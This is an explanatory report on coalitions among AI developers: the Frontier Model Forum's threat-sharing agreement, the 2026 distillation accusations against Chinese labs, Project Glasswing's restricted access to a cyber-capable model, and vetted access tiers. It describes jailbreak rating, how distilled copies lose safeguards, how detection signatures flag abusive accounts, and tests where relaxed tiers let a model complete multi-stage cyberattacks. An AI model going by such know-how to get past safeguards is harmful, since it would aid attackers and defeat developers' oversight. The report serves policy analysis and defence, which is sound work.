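# Coalitions of AI developers that share threat signals or restrict access to models: security, competition and accountability

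## What these coalitions are and what they share or withhold

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence models, include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They compete for many of the same customers, but since 2023 they have also cooperated on security. Some labs now tell each other when they catch someone copying or misusing their models, and some let only selected organisations use a model they consider dangerous. Either practice creates a coalition, a standing arrangement in which labs, or one lab and its partners, share security information or access on terms that outsiders do not get. The outsiders can be rival firms, independent researchers, governments or ordinary users.

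Two events in April 2026, one day apart, illustrate the two practices. On 6 April, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three rivals had begun working together against Chinese competitors who were extracting results from American models. The technique is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Labs do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. It becomes adversarial distillation when a company gathers another's outputs in breach of its terms. The three firms were sharing data on such attempts through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit they founded with Microsoft. The fuller text of the report, in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, relies mostly on unnamed people familiar with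 the matter. OpenAI confirmed its part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a new model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic chose not to put the model on general sale. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies ... access to its unreleased Claude Mythos model*, reported that a group of large technology and security firms would use it for defensive work, along with roughly 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic said it hoped to deploy models of this class widely once it had new safeguards. Until then, the chosen defenders would have time to use the capability before attackers have an equivalent one.

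Each event left a group of large companies with something that others lacked, but the agreements behind them differed. Competitors made an arrangement with each other over distillation, while in Glasswing one company decided what to do with its own product and then picked its partners.

### Four kinds of arrangement

It helps to sort coalitions by what the parties agree and by whether those parties compete. Four kinds result.

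In a threat exchange, rival labs tell each other about attacks and attackers. Each lab can still sell what it likes to whomever it likes. The information only helps it recognise abuse sooner, for example by spotting a pattern of linked accounts that another lab has already seen. Hindustan Times noted that cybersecurity companies have long shared data in this way.

In a restricted access programme, a single lab releases a model, or some of its abilities, only to organisations it approves, and it does not need rivals' consent. Glasswing is the best-known case, and OpenAI runs a comparable programme for security practitioners, Trusted Access for Cyber.

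Rivals can also set common safety standards. In autumn 2026 the Forum published a scale for rating jailbreaks, which are reproducible techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria: how much capability it adds, how wide a range of attacks it opens, and how easily someone can deploy it and discover it. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains that each score runs from zero to three and that added capability matters most. A jailbreak that makes a model flood a website with traffic scores low on added capability, because an attacker can already buy that service on the black market. One that makes the model as useful for attacks as it would be without safeguards scores three. The Forum wants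 the scale to work across vendors, so that a security team at one company can read a finding from another and know what to fix first. Version 1.0 is a draft, and the Forum does not yet know whether different assessors reach similar ratings.

Finally, labs could make a pacing agreement to limit how fast they develop or release more capable models. The only available example is a proposal. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reported on 4 December that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had repeatedly called for a slowdown, but it reported no agreement between labs to carry one out.

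| Kind of arrangement | Example and members | What the members share or withhold | Who stays outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat exchange | The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | They share vulnerabilities, threats and signs of dangerous capabilities; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also share data on model copying | The Chinese labs that Anthropic accuses of copying (DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax), and other developers such as Mistral and Cohere |
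| Restricted access programme | Project Glasswing: Anthropic, 11 named launch partners and over 40 further organisations | Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview from general sale, gives partners access for defensive work and promises to publish lessons | Every other software maker, researcher and user; OpenAI and Meta are not among the named partners |
| Common safety standards | The Forum's jailbreak rating framework, with public support from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI | They share a public method of scoring and withhold nothing from readers | Non-members, who can comment until 21 December 2026 but have no seat when the Forum and its members revise the text |
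| Pacing agreement | None yet; Amodei has called for a slowdown | Signatories would hold back faster development or earlier release | Customers waiting for better models, and any lab that did not sign |

Some real arrangements fit more than one row. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* describes the Paris call for AI safety and security, a declaration that six governments and ten AI companies signed in November 2026. The companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, agreed to develop and follow common technical standards. They also agreed to shut down their systems when things go wrong, which goes beyond setting standards and comes closer to limiting deployment. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign. Nobody has yet settled how to enforce the pledges. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning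 a more formal scheme, a standards body that they hope to launch by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

Some joint statements do not create a coalition. The Dumfries House Principles, which technology executives helped to launch at Buckingham Palace in December 2026, call for developers and deployers to share responsibility for foreseeable harms. They do not give the companies represented at the launch any information or access that others lack.

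### The Frontier Model Forum

Two of the four examples come from the Frontier Model Forum. According to its *Publications*, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Forum on 26 July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024. The membership does not appear to have changed since. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, named the same six firms when he testified to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in June 2026. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) adds that all six are party to the voluntary information-sharing agreement. Meta was the only member that did not supply a supporting statement for the jailbreak framework that autumn, but this is weak evidence that it has left.

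The Forum's stated purposes have narrowed a little. The Decoder's *Big AI unites in Frontier Model Forum* recorded that at the launch they included support for applications that address society's problems. Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* now lists three mandates: to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help industry, government, academia and civil society share information. The Forum focuses mainly on the risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. It is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the American tax category for business associations, and its member firms fund it through fees and supply its operating board. It says that it does not lobby. It is tiny compared with its members. Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives operating revenue of $2 million in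 fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025.

To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least twelve months, so a developer some months behind the leader can still qualify. The Forum's *Membership* also requires applicants to publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, publish guidelines for handling those risks, have review processes that may delay or suspend a release, support outside research and evaluation, and commit to funding the Forum's safety work for at least three years. A small developer, a university laboratory or a company that only buys AI services would have trouble meeting the first condition, whatever its safety record.

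The information-sharing agreement dates from March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says that the Forum worked on its scope for about a year with experts and lawyers from the member firms. The agreement covers three categories of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as a jailbreak or a way to poison training data;
- threats, such as the identity or methods of someone trying to gain unauthorised access to a model;
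- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack or act autonomously.

These categories differ in what they could reveal to a competitor. A jailbreak report reveals little about a company's plans. News that a company's unreleased model has crossed a cyber capability threshold is a safety warning, but it could also help rivals predict what that company will soon be able to sell.

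When the three firms help each other detect distillation, they may be protecting the public from a copied model that lacks safeguards, protecting their income from a cheaper competitor, or both. Meserole made a reasonable security argument to Congress that a copied model can inherit the teacher's abilities without its safeguards, and that once someone releases the copy openly, anyone can misuse it. But Hindustan Times also cited an estimate by US officials that unauthorised distillation costs American labs billions of dollars in annual profit, and it noted that the labs had not shown how far Chinese progress depends on the practice. People familiar with the exchange between the firms said that it remained limited because the companies did not know what competition law lets them share, and Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance.

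### Why Project Glasswing is hard to classify

A firm's decision to withhold its own product normally concerns only the firm and its customers. Anthropic built Mythos Preview and decided who could use it, but Glasswing is not simply a case of one company acting alone.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 partners, including Apple, NVIDIA, Broadcom, Cisco, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase. Among the other five, Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft compete in cloud computing, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks compete in security software. Google also competes with Anthropic in training frontier models, while using Anthropic's model as a launch partner and providing one of the cloud services through which other participants reach it. Four of the Forum's six members, counting Anthropic, are also in Glasswing.

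How these partners share their findings therefore matters, and the two accounts from April differ slightly on this. Anthropic says that it will share what it learns so that the whole industry benefits, while Nolan writes that the partner companies will share their learnings with the wider industry. If each partner reports only to Anthropic, and Anthropic publishes the lessons, competitors don't have to tell each other anything in private. If CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks compare results before the public sees them, under terms that both have accepted, the programme starts to work like a threat exchange between rivals. If the partners then agreed which products to offer based on those results, or whom to exclude from the next round, security would no longer explain their actions. Neither account reports anything of that kind, but one programme can contain both a single firm's decision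 and an agreement among rivals, and each needs to be judged separately.

Membership may also matter commercially. Nolan recalls that when Fortune revealed in March that Mythos existed, shares in seven security companies fell by between 5% and 11%, as investors worried that such models would reduce demand for traditional security products. Two of the seven, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, became launch partners a few weeks later. The other five, Zscaler, SentinelOne, Okta, Netskope and Tenable, did not, though any of them may be among the 40-odd organisations that Anthropic did not name on its project page.

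### Market power, foreclosure and concerted action

Competition law (called antitrust law in the United States) has its own terms for the harm that outsiders might suffer, and they are easier to follow with an example that doesn't involve computers.

Market power is the ability to raise prices, lower quality or exclude rivals without losing enough business to make it unprofitable. It depends more on the alternatives customers have than on the size of the supplier. Suppose a single depot supplies bottled gas to all the restaurants on an island, and the next supplier is a day away by ferry. The depot's owner has market power because she can raise her price by a fifth and lose almost no orders. A much larger depot on the mainland, with three competitors on the same street, might have none.

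Now the owner opens her own restaurant and stops delivering gas to the one across the road, so her rival cannot cook. This is foreclosure, which means denying rivals an input or customers they need to compete. Delivering late or charging the rival a higher price could do much of the same damage. If the rival could easily buy gas elsewhere, the owner would lose a sale and achieve little by refusing, so inquiries into foreclosure usually begin with market power.

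Concerted action is conduct that separate firms agree on. Suppose the owners of the only two depots both promise the established restaurants not to supply a newcomer. If only one depot had refused, the newcomer could have bought from the other, but the agreement removes that option. Competition law therefore treats concerted action more strictly than a decision one firm takes alone.

Gas can also explode, so suppose that the owner of the island's only depot refuses to supply any kitchen that fails a leak test. The test prevents fires, but it may also keep a new restaurant closed for the whole tourist season while the owner's own restaurant fills up. To judge the rule, we can ask whether the test finds the leaks that cause fires, whether a quicker test would find them too, and whether her own kitchen has to pass it. Her motive does not help much, because an honest owner and a cynical one could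 set the same rule.

Mythos Preview resembles the bottled gas only to the extent that partners could get nothing equivalent elsewhere, and the evidence on that is mixed. In a draft accidentally made public in March, Anthropic called the model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". In June, Meserole told Congress that such abilities had followed a long-standing trend. He said a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved a complex test range built by the UK AI Security Institute and had the highest success rate for the computation it used on a range of tasks. Both labs fund the body he runs, but the institute did the evaluation he cited. If he is right, Mythos Preview's head start may have been short-lived, along with any market power that came from that model alone. The security case for restricting a model is strongest when it is far ahead of all others, which is also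 when its owner has the most power over those without access.

The central difficulty with all four kinds of arrangement is deciding when a restriction that reduces danger also reduces competition, and who may judge whether the added safety justifies the lost competition. The labs know most about the danger, but they also stand to gain from some of the restrictions. Competition authorities are used to measuring lost competition but would need outside help to decide whether a model is too dangerous to sell. Security agencies are more used to assessing danger but would need help measuring the effect on competition. Outsiders harmed by a restriction often cannot examine the model or read the terms on which others use it.

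## Sharing detection signatures between rival labs

When a lab closes an abusive account, its owner can open another at a rival lab that does not know about the abuse. The first lab can warn the second by sharing a detection signature, which is a pattern, such as a group of linked accounts or a recurring form of query, that labs use to recognise a known kind of abuse. Online platforms already share signatures of known terrorist and child-abuse images. Signatures of AI misuse are harder to interpret because the same pattern may come from a criminal, a competitor or a researcher with an unusual workload.

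### How a signature passes from one lab to another

A lab holds its users' registration and payment details, records when and from where their requests arrive, and runs classifiers (programs that sort requests by type) on what they ask for. A single request rarely proves a user's intent, since a question about a software flaw could come from an attacker or from the engineer who has to fix it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) makes the same point about model copying, where a prompt can look harmless until large numbers of coordinated accounts send variants of it.

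Once analysts have found such a group, they work out which features of the case are likely to recur and draft a pattern from them. They can then run the pattern over past traffic to see how many known abusers and how many lawful customers it flags. If it flags too many lawful customers, they narrow it or combine it with other evidence.

The raw evidence contains much that the lab should not give a rival, including customers' names and conversations and clues to how its classifiers work. The lab can send only technical indicators, a general description of the behaviour, a date and its level of confidence. For an identifier such as an email address, it can send a hash, a code computed from the address, which the recipient compares with hashes of its own records. This protects customers only partly, because the recipient learns from a match that one of its customers also uses the rival's service.

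The recipient searches its own records for matches and treats each one as a lead. The sender may have made a mistake, an internet address may have changed hands, or a whole university may share it, so the recipient's analysts need to check what the matching accounts did on its service before they restrict anyone. If they confirm the abuse, they can limit or close the accounts and watch for similar ones. They can also tell the sender what they found, so that it can correct a bad signature.

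### What the Forum's agreement allows

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement of March 2025 gives its six member firms a way to share detection signatures. Of the three categories it covers, most signatures would fall under threats, which include technical indicators of an attack. While the firms' lawyers were settling the terms, the Forum also tried the simpler step of alerting researchers at other member firms when Anthropic published jailbreaks or OpenAI published a threat report.

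*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a May 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, gives the fullest public account of the safeguards. According to the brief, the Forum built legal and technical systems to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. The brief lists nine permitted uses of shared information, including threat detection, model evaluation, safety research and fixing a firm's own security gaps. Most are described as limited to safety and security. For example, a member could not properly use a warning about a rival's unreleased model to plan its prices.

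One of the nine uses is close to ordinary product development. Members may use what they learn to inform "safety-specific model development practices", including by generating training data to fix known safety gaps. A model that resists jailbreaks is safer and also easier to sell to customers such as banks. None of the nine descriptions covers what a member may do to the people it detects, such as closing an account, or mentions telling the user why or hearing an appeal.

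The public knows little about how the agreement works in practice. The only documents listed on *FMF Information Sharing*, the Frontier Model Forum's page on the mechanism, are the 2025 announcement, a progress report from February 2026 and the brief from May, and none of them reproduces the agreement. A participant in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* could not tell how the Forum would enforce the terms, "if at all", because the full text isn't public.

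The Frontier Model Forum's February *Progress Update* says that members exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that this helped them improve their systems. It says they also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts in biology and cybersecurity, which have both harmless and dangerous uses. The report does not show how many warnings the firms sent, how many the recipients confirmed or whether any attack failed as a result. The Forum has a good reason to keep the signatures themselves secret, since attackers would read them too, but publishing annual totals would give attackers much less information.

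The exchange can also leave governments uninformed. The Forum's brief distinguishes voluntary information sharing from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority, often because the law requires it. It argues that taking part in an exchange should not by itself trigger a duty to report, because companies would then share less with each other. They probably would, but under this arrangement six large competitors can discuss a threat without any regulator hearing of it.

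In February the Forum planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. In May it was still working on that expansion.

### The 2026 exchange on distillation

On 23 February 2026, a week after the progress report, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying its model Claude on an industrial scale. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make more than 16 million exchanges (each a prompt and the model's reply). It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

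DeepSeek therefore accounted for about 1% of the total exchanges, although OpenAI had singled it out in a memo to Congress that same month. But the number of exchanges is a poor measure of what a copier gains. According to Anthropic, some of DeepSeek's requests made Claude grade answers against criteria. A developer can use such grades to train its own model, so a few of them may be worth more than many ordinary replies.

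Anthropic said it had attributed each campaign "with high confidence", using IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. It traced the metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. For MiniMax, Anthropic also compared the campaign's timing with the company's published product plans. It detected that campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. A match to named employees is fairly strong evidence, but Anthropic described the records without publishing them, so outsiders cannot check it.

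In some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic also said that it was sharing technical indicators with other labs, cloud providers and authorities. Some sharing was therefore happening about six weeks before Bloomberg Law reported that the three American firms were cooperating through the Forum, and it extended beyond the Forum's members. A second company's sighting makes an accusation more credible if it rests on that company's own evidence, but it adds no independent evidence if the company only recognised an indicator that the first had sent.

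DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax do not appear to have responded publicly to the figures. The fullest Chinese rebuttal concerns a later accusation. In June, Anthropic wrote in a letter seen by Reuters that operators linked to Alibaba had carried out the largest distillation campaign it knew of. Chen and Zhang (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, that Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment. They quoted Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said the whole industry uses distillation. He is right that the practice is common, and Anthropic says it uses distillation too, but this doesn't address whether Alibaba's people used fraudulent accounts.

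The dispute grew in the autumn. On 8 September, a US National Security Agency advisory accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Anthropic separately named seven China-based labs. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of another outlet's report, puts one Alibaba operation at 151 million exchanges, about nine times the February total for three labs. The practice may have grown that much, or Anthropic may have become better at finding it. Later that month, China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

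### What sharing gains and what a mistake costs

Labs want to share detection signatures because sharing makes each of them more likely to learn of a campaign. For example, if a campaign targets three labs and each independently has a 40% chance of spotting it, sharing raises each lab's chance of knowing about it from 40% to about 78%. A lab then stays unaware only if all three miss the campaign, which has a probability of 0.6³, or about 22%.

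The real gain is probably smaller, because labs that use similar methods tend to miss the same campaigns. If they missed exactly the same ones, sharing would leave the figure at 40%. Signatures also have to arrive in time. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If legal review takes two weeks, the campaign may have changed before other labs receive the signature.

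By the same calculation, if a fourth lab with the same skill joined the exchange, every member's chance of a warning would rise to 87%. The three original members would gain about 9 percentage points each, while the newcomer would gain 47. Members therefore have only a modest interest in admitting another developer, even when its users would benefit a great deal.

Mistakes also spread through an exchange. A hypothetical lab has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 are abusive (Anthropic's figure for the accounts it caught, used here for scale). Its detector catches 90% of the abusers and wrongly flags 1% of lawful users, so it flags 21,600 abusive accounts and 99,760 lawful ones. More than four in five flags are wrong because lawful users outnumber abusers by more than 400 to one. If the false-positive rate falls to 0.01%, the wrong flags drop to about 1,000 and roughly 96% of all flags are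 right. Anthropic's February post gives no false-positive rate.

A user wrongly flagged and blocked by one lab can go to a competitor, but if three labs act on the same flag, the user loses access to all three. That would be serious for a business, because those labs may supply most of the market. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* cites an estimate by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together held almost 90% of the enterprise market for language models at the end of 2025. The business could still use open models and smaller suppliers, but it might have to rebuild its software around them.

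The rule for acting on a flag matters as much as the quality of the detector. Suppose the same 10 million users have accounts with all three labs, and each lab runs a detector with the original 90% and 1% rates. The results below assume that the detectors err independently.

| Rule for blocking | Abusive users shut out of all three labs | Lawful users shut out of all three labs |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab acts only on its own flag | About 17,500 | About 10 |
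| All three block when any one lab flags | About 23,980 | About 296,000 |
| All three block when at least two labs flag | About 23,330 | About 3,000 |

Requiring two flags keeps nearly all of the benefit and removes about 99% of the harm to lawful users. The reduction in harm would be smaller in practice, because a scientist who sends thousands of unusual prompts may look suspicious to every detector. The requirement also suits blocking better than warning. In the earlier example, where each lab has a 40% chance of noticing a campaign, waiting for two labs to notice would cut the chance of a warning to 35%, which is lower than one lab's chance alone. So it makes sense for a lab to pass on a warning early and for the recipient to block only after finding its own evidence.

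### Protecting the public or protecting a product

Even when a flag is accurate, acting on it may not benefit the public. Suppose that a hundred linked accounts are sending a lab coding tasks in bulk. The same signature could match a criminal gang using the answers to build ransomware or a start-up using them to train a cheaper coding assistant. Warning other labs about the gang protects people who have never dealt with any of the labs. Warning them about the start-up protects the labs' products, and the public gains only if the assistant would have been dangerous.

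The labs' main argument is that a copied model loses the original's safeguards because of how distillation works. A student model learns from examples its developer collects from a teacher model. If the developer collects only good answers to coding questions, the student learns to code but sees few examples of the teacher refusing harmful requests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* warns that such a model can keep strong coding abilities, which are useful for cyberattacks, while learning little or none of the teacher's safety training. Anthropic adds that foreign governments could use copied abilities for hacking, disinformation and surveillance.

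Copying a model could plausibly leave out its safeguards, but safeguards can be missing for other reasons. A developer can add safety training to a copied model or neglect it in an original one. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, whether or not it was copied. Copying does let a developer with few scruples get a capable model sooner. Nobody has published how much sooner, though that figure would matter most. EconoTimes points out that neither the American advisory nor Anthropic's disclosure measures how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole.

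Evidence of actual harm is also limited. Meserole told Congress that attackers had used DeepSeek's models, citing a February 2025 report. This shows that people misuse the models, but not that distillation gave them the abilities the attackers used. He also cited threat reports by Google and Anthropic about criminals and state-linked groups that had already used frontier models in attacks. Safeguards at the leading labs evidently reduce misuse without ending it, so a guarded original and an unguarded copy differ only in degree. Testing suspected copies and their originals on the same dangerous tasks would help measure that difference.

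The commercial motive is easier to document. Hindustan Times reported that American firms were concerned that imitations could undercut them on price and take their customers. Most Chinese labs publish their models' weights, which makes the models cheaper to use, while American labs with closed models need paying customers to recover hundreds of billions of dollars in spending on data centres and other infrastructure. Anthropic says that the three campaigns targeted Claude's "most differentiated capabilities", which it lists as coding, tool use and carrying out long tasks. Businesses pay for these abilities, which are also among those that make a model useful to a hacker, so the choice of target fits both motives.

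Anthropic also argues that distillation weakens American export controls on advanced chips because it lets Chinese labs close a gap that the controls are meant to preserve. People who believe a Chinese lead in AI would endanger the public will see slowing a Chinese competitor as largely the same thing as protecting the public, while people who doubt this will see a trade dispute. Sharing detection signatures can't resolve that disagreement, and it is questionable whether private companies should resolve it by deciding whom to serve.

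Detection also places a burden on researchers and small developers. The Forum acknowledges in its brief on distillation that every method it describes also has benign uses, which makes detection difficult. For example, one method is to have a strong model grade a weaker model's answers and explain the grades, which AI researchers do routinely. Anthropic responded to the February campaigns partly by tightening checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups. It had found people exploiting those routes, but honest users now have to prove more about themselves as well. A software developer in Shanghai who buys access to Claude through a reseller breaks Anthropic's ban on commercial use in China without copying anything, and a signature built around the reseller would also catch her.

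The limits of legitimate copying are disputed, and Fortune (2026) questioned where wrongdoing ends and standard industry practice begins. Each lab sets its own limits in its terms of service, which can forbid customers from using its models' answers to build a competing product. Such a term may be reasonable between a seller and a buyer, but if three labs enforce each other's terms, a firm that breaks one lab's rule about competing products may lose access to all three. The security categories in the Forum's agreement don't obviously extend that far. They cover "unauthorized access or manipulation", which fits a network of fraudulent accounts but is a strained description of a start-up that pays for an account under its own name and trains on the answers.

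The same mixture of purposes also raises legal doubts. US antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, but they were considering information about threats like malware, not about a rival's training methods. Meserole asked for general guidance on what labs may share and added that greater clarity on adversarial distillation "would be especially valuable".

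Critics see the exchange as part of a wider contest over who may offer capable models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported in July that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful models with published weights. It noted that labs with closed models stand to benefit if open ones attract more scrutiny. Researchers, start-ups and supporters of open models replied that competition and scientific progress depend on broad access. A commercial interest doesn't make a warning false, but it is a good reason to ask that each distillation signature come with evidence that a copied model would endanger someone. Ransomware signatures don't need this additional evidence because they already show a danger.

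### The proposed government centre and its alternatives

A channel with a wider membership might be less exposed to the labs' commercial interests. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC. Many industries already have an ISAC, a body through which companies exchange warnings about attacks. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan gave the task jointly to the White House's cyber director, the Department of Homeland Security and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

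The centre does not appear to have opened. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported in February that government and industry were still discussing it. Nick Andersen of the Department of Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) knew of no completion date. In November, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that the new task force did not include CISA. Experts told Geller that it could therefore struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators. Ten days later, the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). A 2015 law that protects companies sharing cyber-threat information was then close to expiring.

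Some of those who run existing channels doubt that a new one is necessary. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* welcomed the plan's interest in sharing but argued for using existing centres. Meserole likewise told Congress that building on trusted relationships would be faster than setting up new institutions. IT-ISAC and the Forum would both keep a larger role if lawmakers agreed. They may be right about speed, since the AI-ISAC was still under discussion half a year after the plan proposed it. But the Forum's channel so far serves six companies, and building on it would not help developers or hospitals that cannot join.

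The government opened a different exchange in the summer. The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* reported that it would connect AI developers, including makers of open models, with providers of essential services. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes the resulting clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, which collects software flaws found by AI systems, checks them and helps distribute fixes. Gold Eagle is closer to Project Glasswing than to the Forum's agreement, because it can tell a hospital which program to patch but is not meant to tell labs which accounts are misusing their models.

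An industry proposal would spread control more widely. In August, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of over 120 organisations associated with Nvidia, published plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* says the draft would let organisations report incidents and near misses in confidence, with independent governance so that no single vendor controls the findings. The exchange would treat open and proprietary systems alike and could publish tests and detection rules for anyone to use. But it would mainly study misbehaving AI agents, for which signatures are less useful. Jacob Krell, a security specialist who supports the plan, said such failures often leave "no signature to match and no fix to deploy".

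## Giving a dangerous model only to chosen defenders

A detection signature helps only after someone has begun to misuse a model. A restricted access programme tries to prevent the misuse by keeping the model away from attackers while defenders use it to repair their software. The security argument for this has four premises:

1. The model finds serious software flaws much faster than people do.
2. Attackers do not have an equivalent.
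3. The chosen defenders can fix enough flaws before attackers catch up.
4. The restriction holds during that time.

If all four are true, the programme gives defenders a useful head start. If attackers already have an equivalent, withholding the model mainly handicaps the defenders who cannot get it. If defenders cannot fix the flaws they find, the programme adds little safety.

### What Glasswing's members get and owe

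Glasswing's members were to use Mythos Preview on their own systems and on open-source software. Anthropic expected them to search code for flaws, test compiled programs without seeing the source code, secure devices such as laptops, and carry out penetration tests, which are simulated attacks done with the owner's permission. Penetration testers and criminals need much the same skills, so often the only difference between a permitted use and a forbidden one is who owns the target.

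Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the preview period. After that, members would pay $25 for every million tokens (fragments of words) the model reads and $125 for every million it writes. At those prices, a scan that reads 10 million tokens and writes 1 million would cost $375. Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security groups, with $2.5 million going through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

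In return, members are to share information and best practices with each other as far as they can. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), members began sharing with each other within weeks. Competing partners can therefore exchange information directly, and Anthropic's announcement sets no limits on what they may share.

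On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many in industries the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements before it got access. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that the new total was about 200 and that Anthropic declined to name the new organisations.

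That month Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5, which the Atlantic Council described as a "safeguarded" version of Mythos. iTnews' *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally* reported that Anthropic soon withdrew its models of this class worldwide, including Fable 5, after a US export control order. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept the older Mythos Preview, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access. A defender who relies on a restricted model can therefore lose it suddenly for reasons unrelated to its own conduct.

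By late August Anthropic was offering the technology more widely, in two forms. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the public got Fable 5, which blocks dual-use cyber work, while Mythos 5, the same model without the block, would run in the background of security products. Customers receive a suggested patch or an alert but cannot instruct the model to write an attack, provided that the product's maker has closed off other ways of steering it. This arrangement reaches many more defenders than direct access does.

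In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes safeguards for security professionals it has vetted. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it allows | Checks and waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Identity or business verification; Anthropic aims to answer in two days |
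| Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration tests, developing exploits (working attacks on a flaw) | Proof of a genuine testing team, background checks; two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Joint review with the US government; no target time |

Existing Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access. The other levels differ greatly in how much help they allow. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten multi-stage cyber operations and five attempts at each. With ordinary safeguards, the model did not get past the first prompt in any of the 50 trials. With Defense Access, it completed four, and the safeguards interrupted the other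 46. With Red Team Access, it was never blocked and completed 34. An impostor with Defense Access would therefore get little help with an attack, but one with Red Team Access would have a capable assistant, so safety at that level depends mostly on vetting and monitoring.

### How OpenAI's arrangements compare

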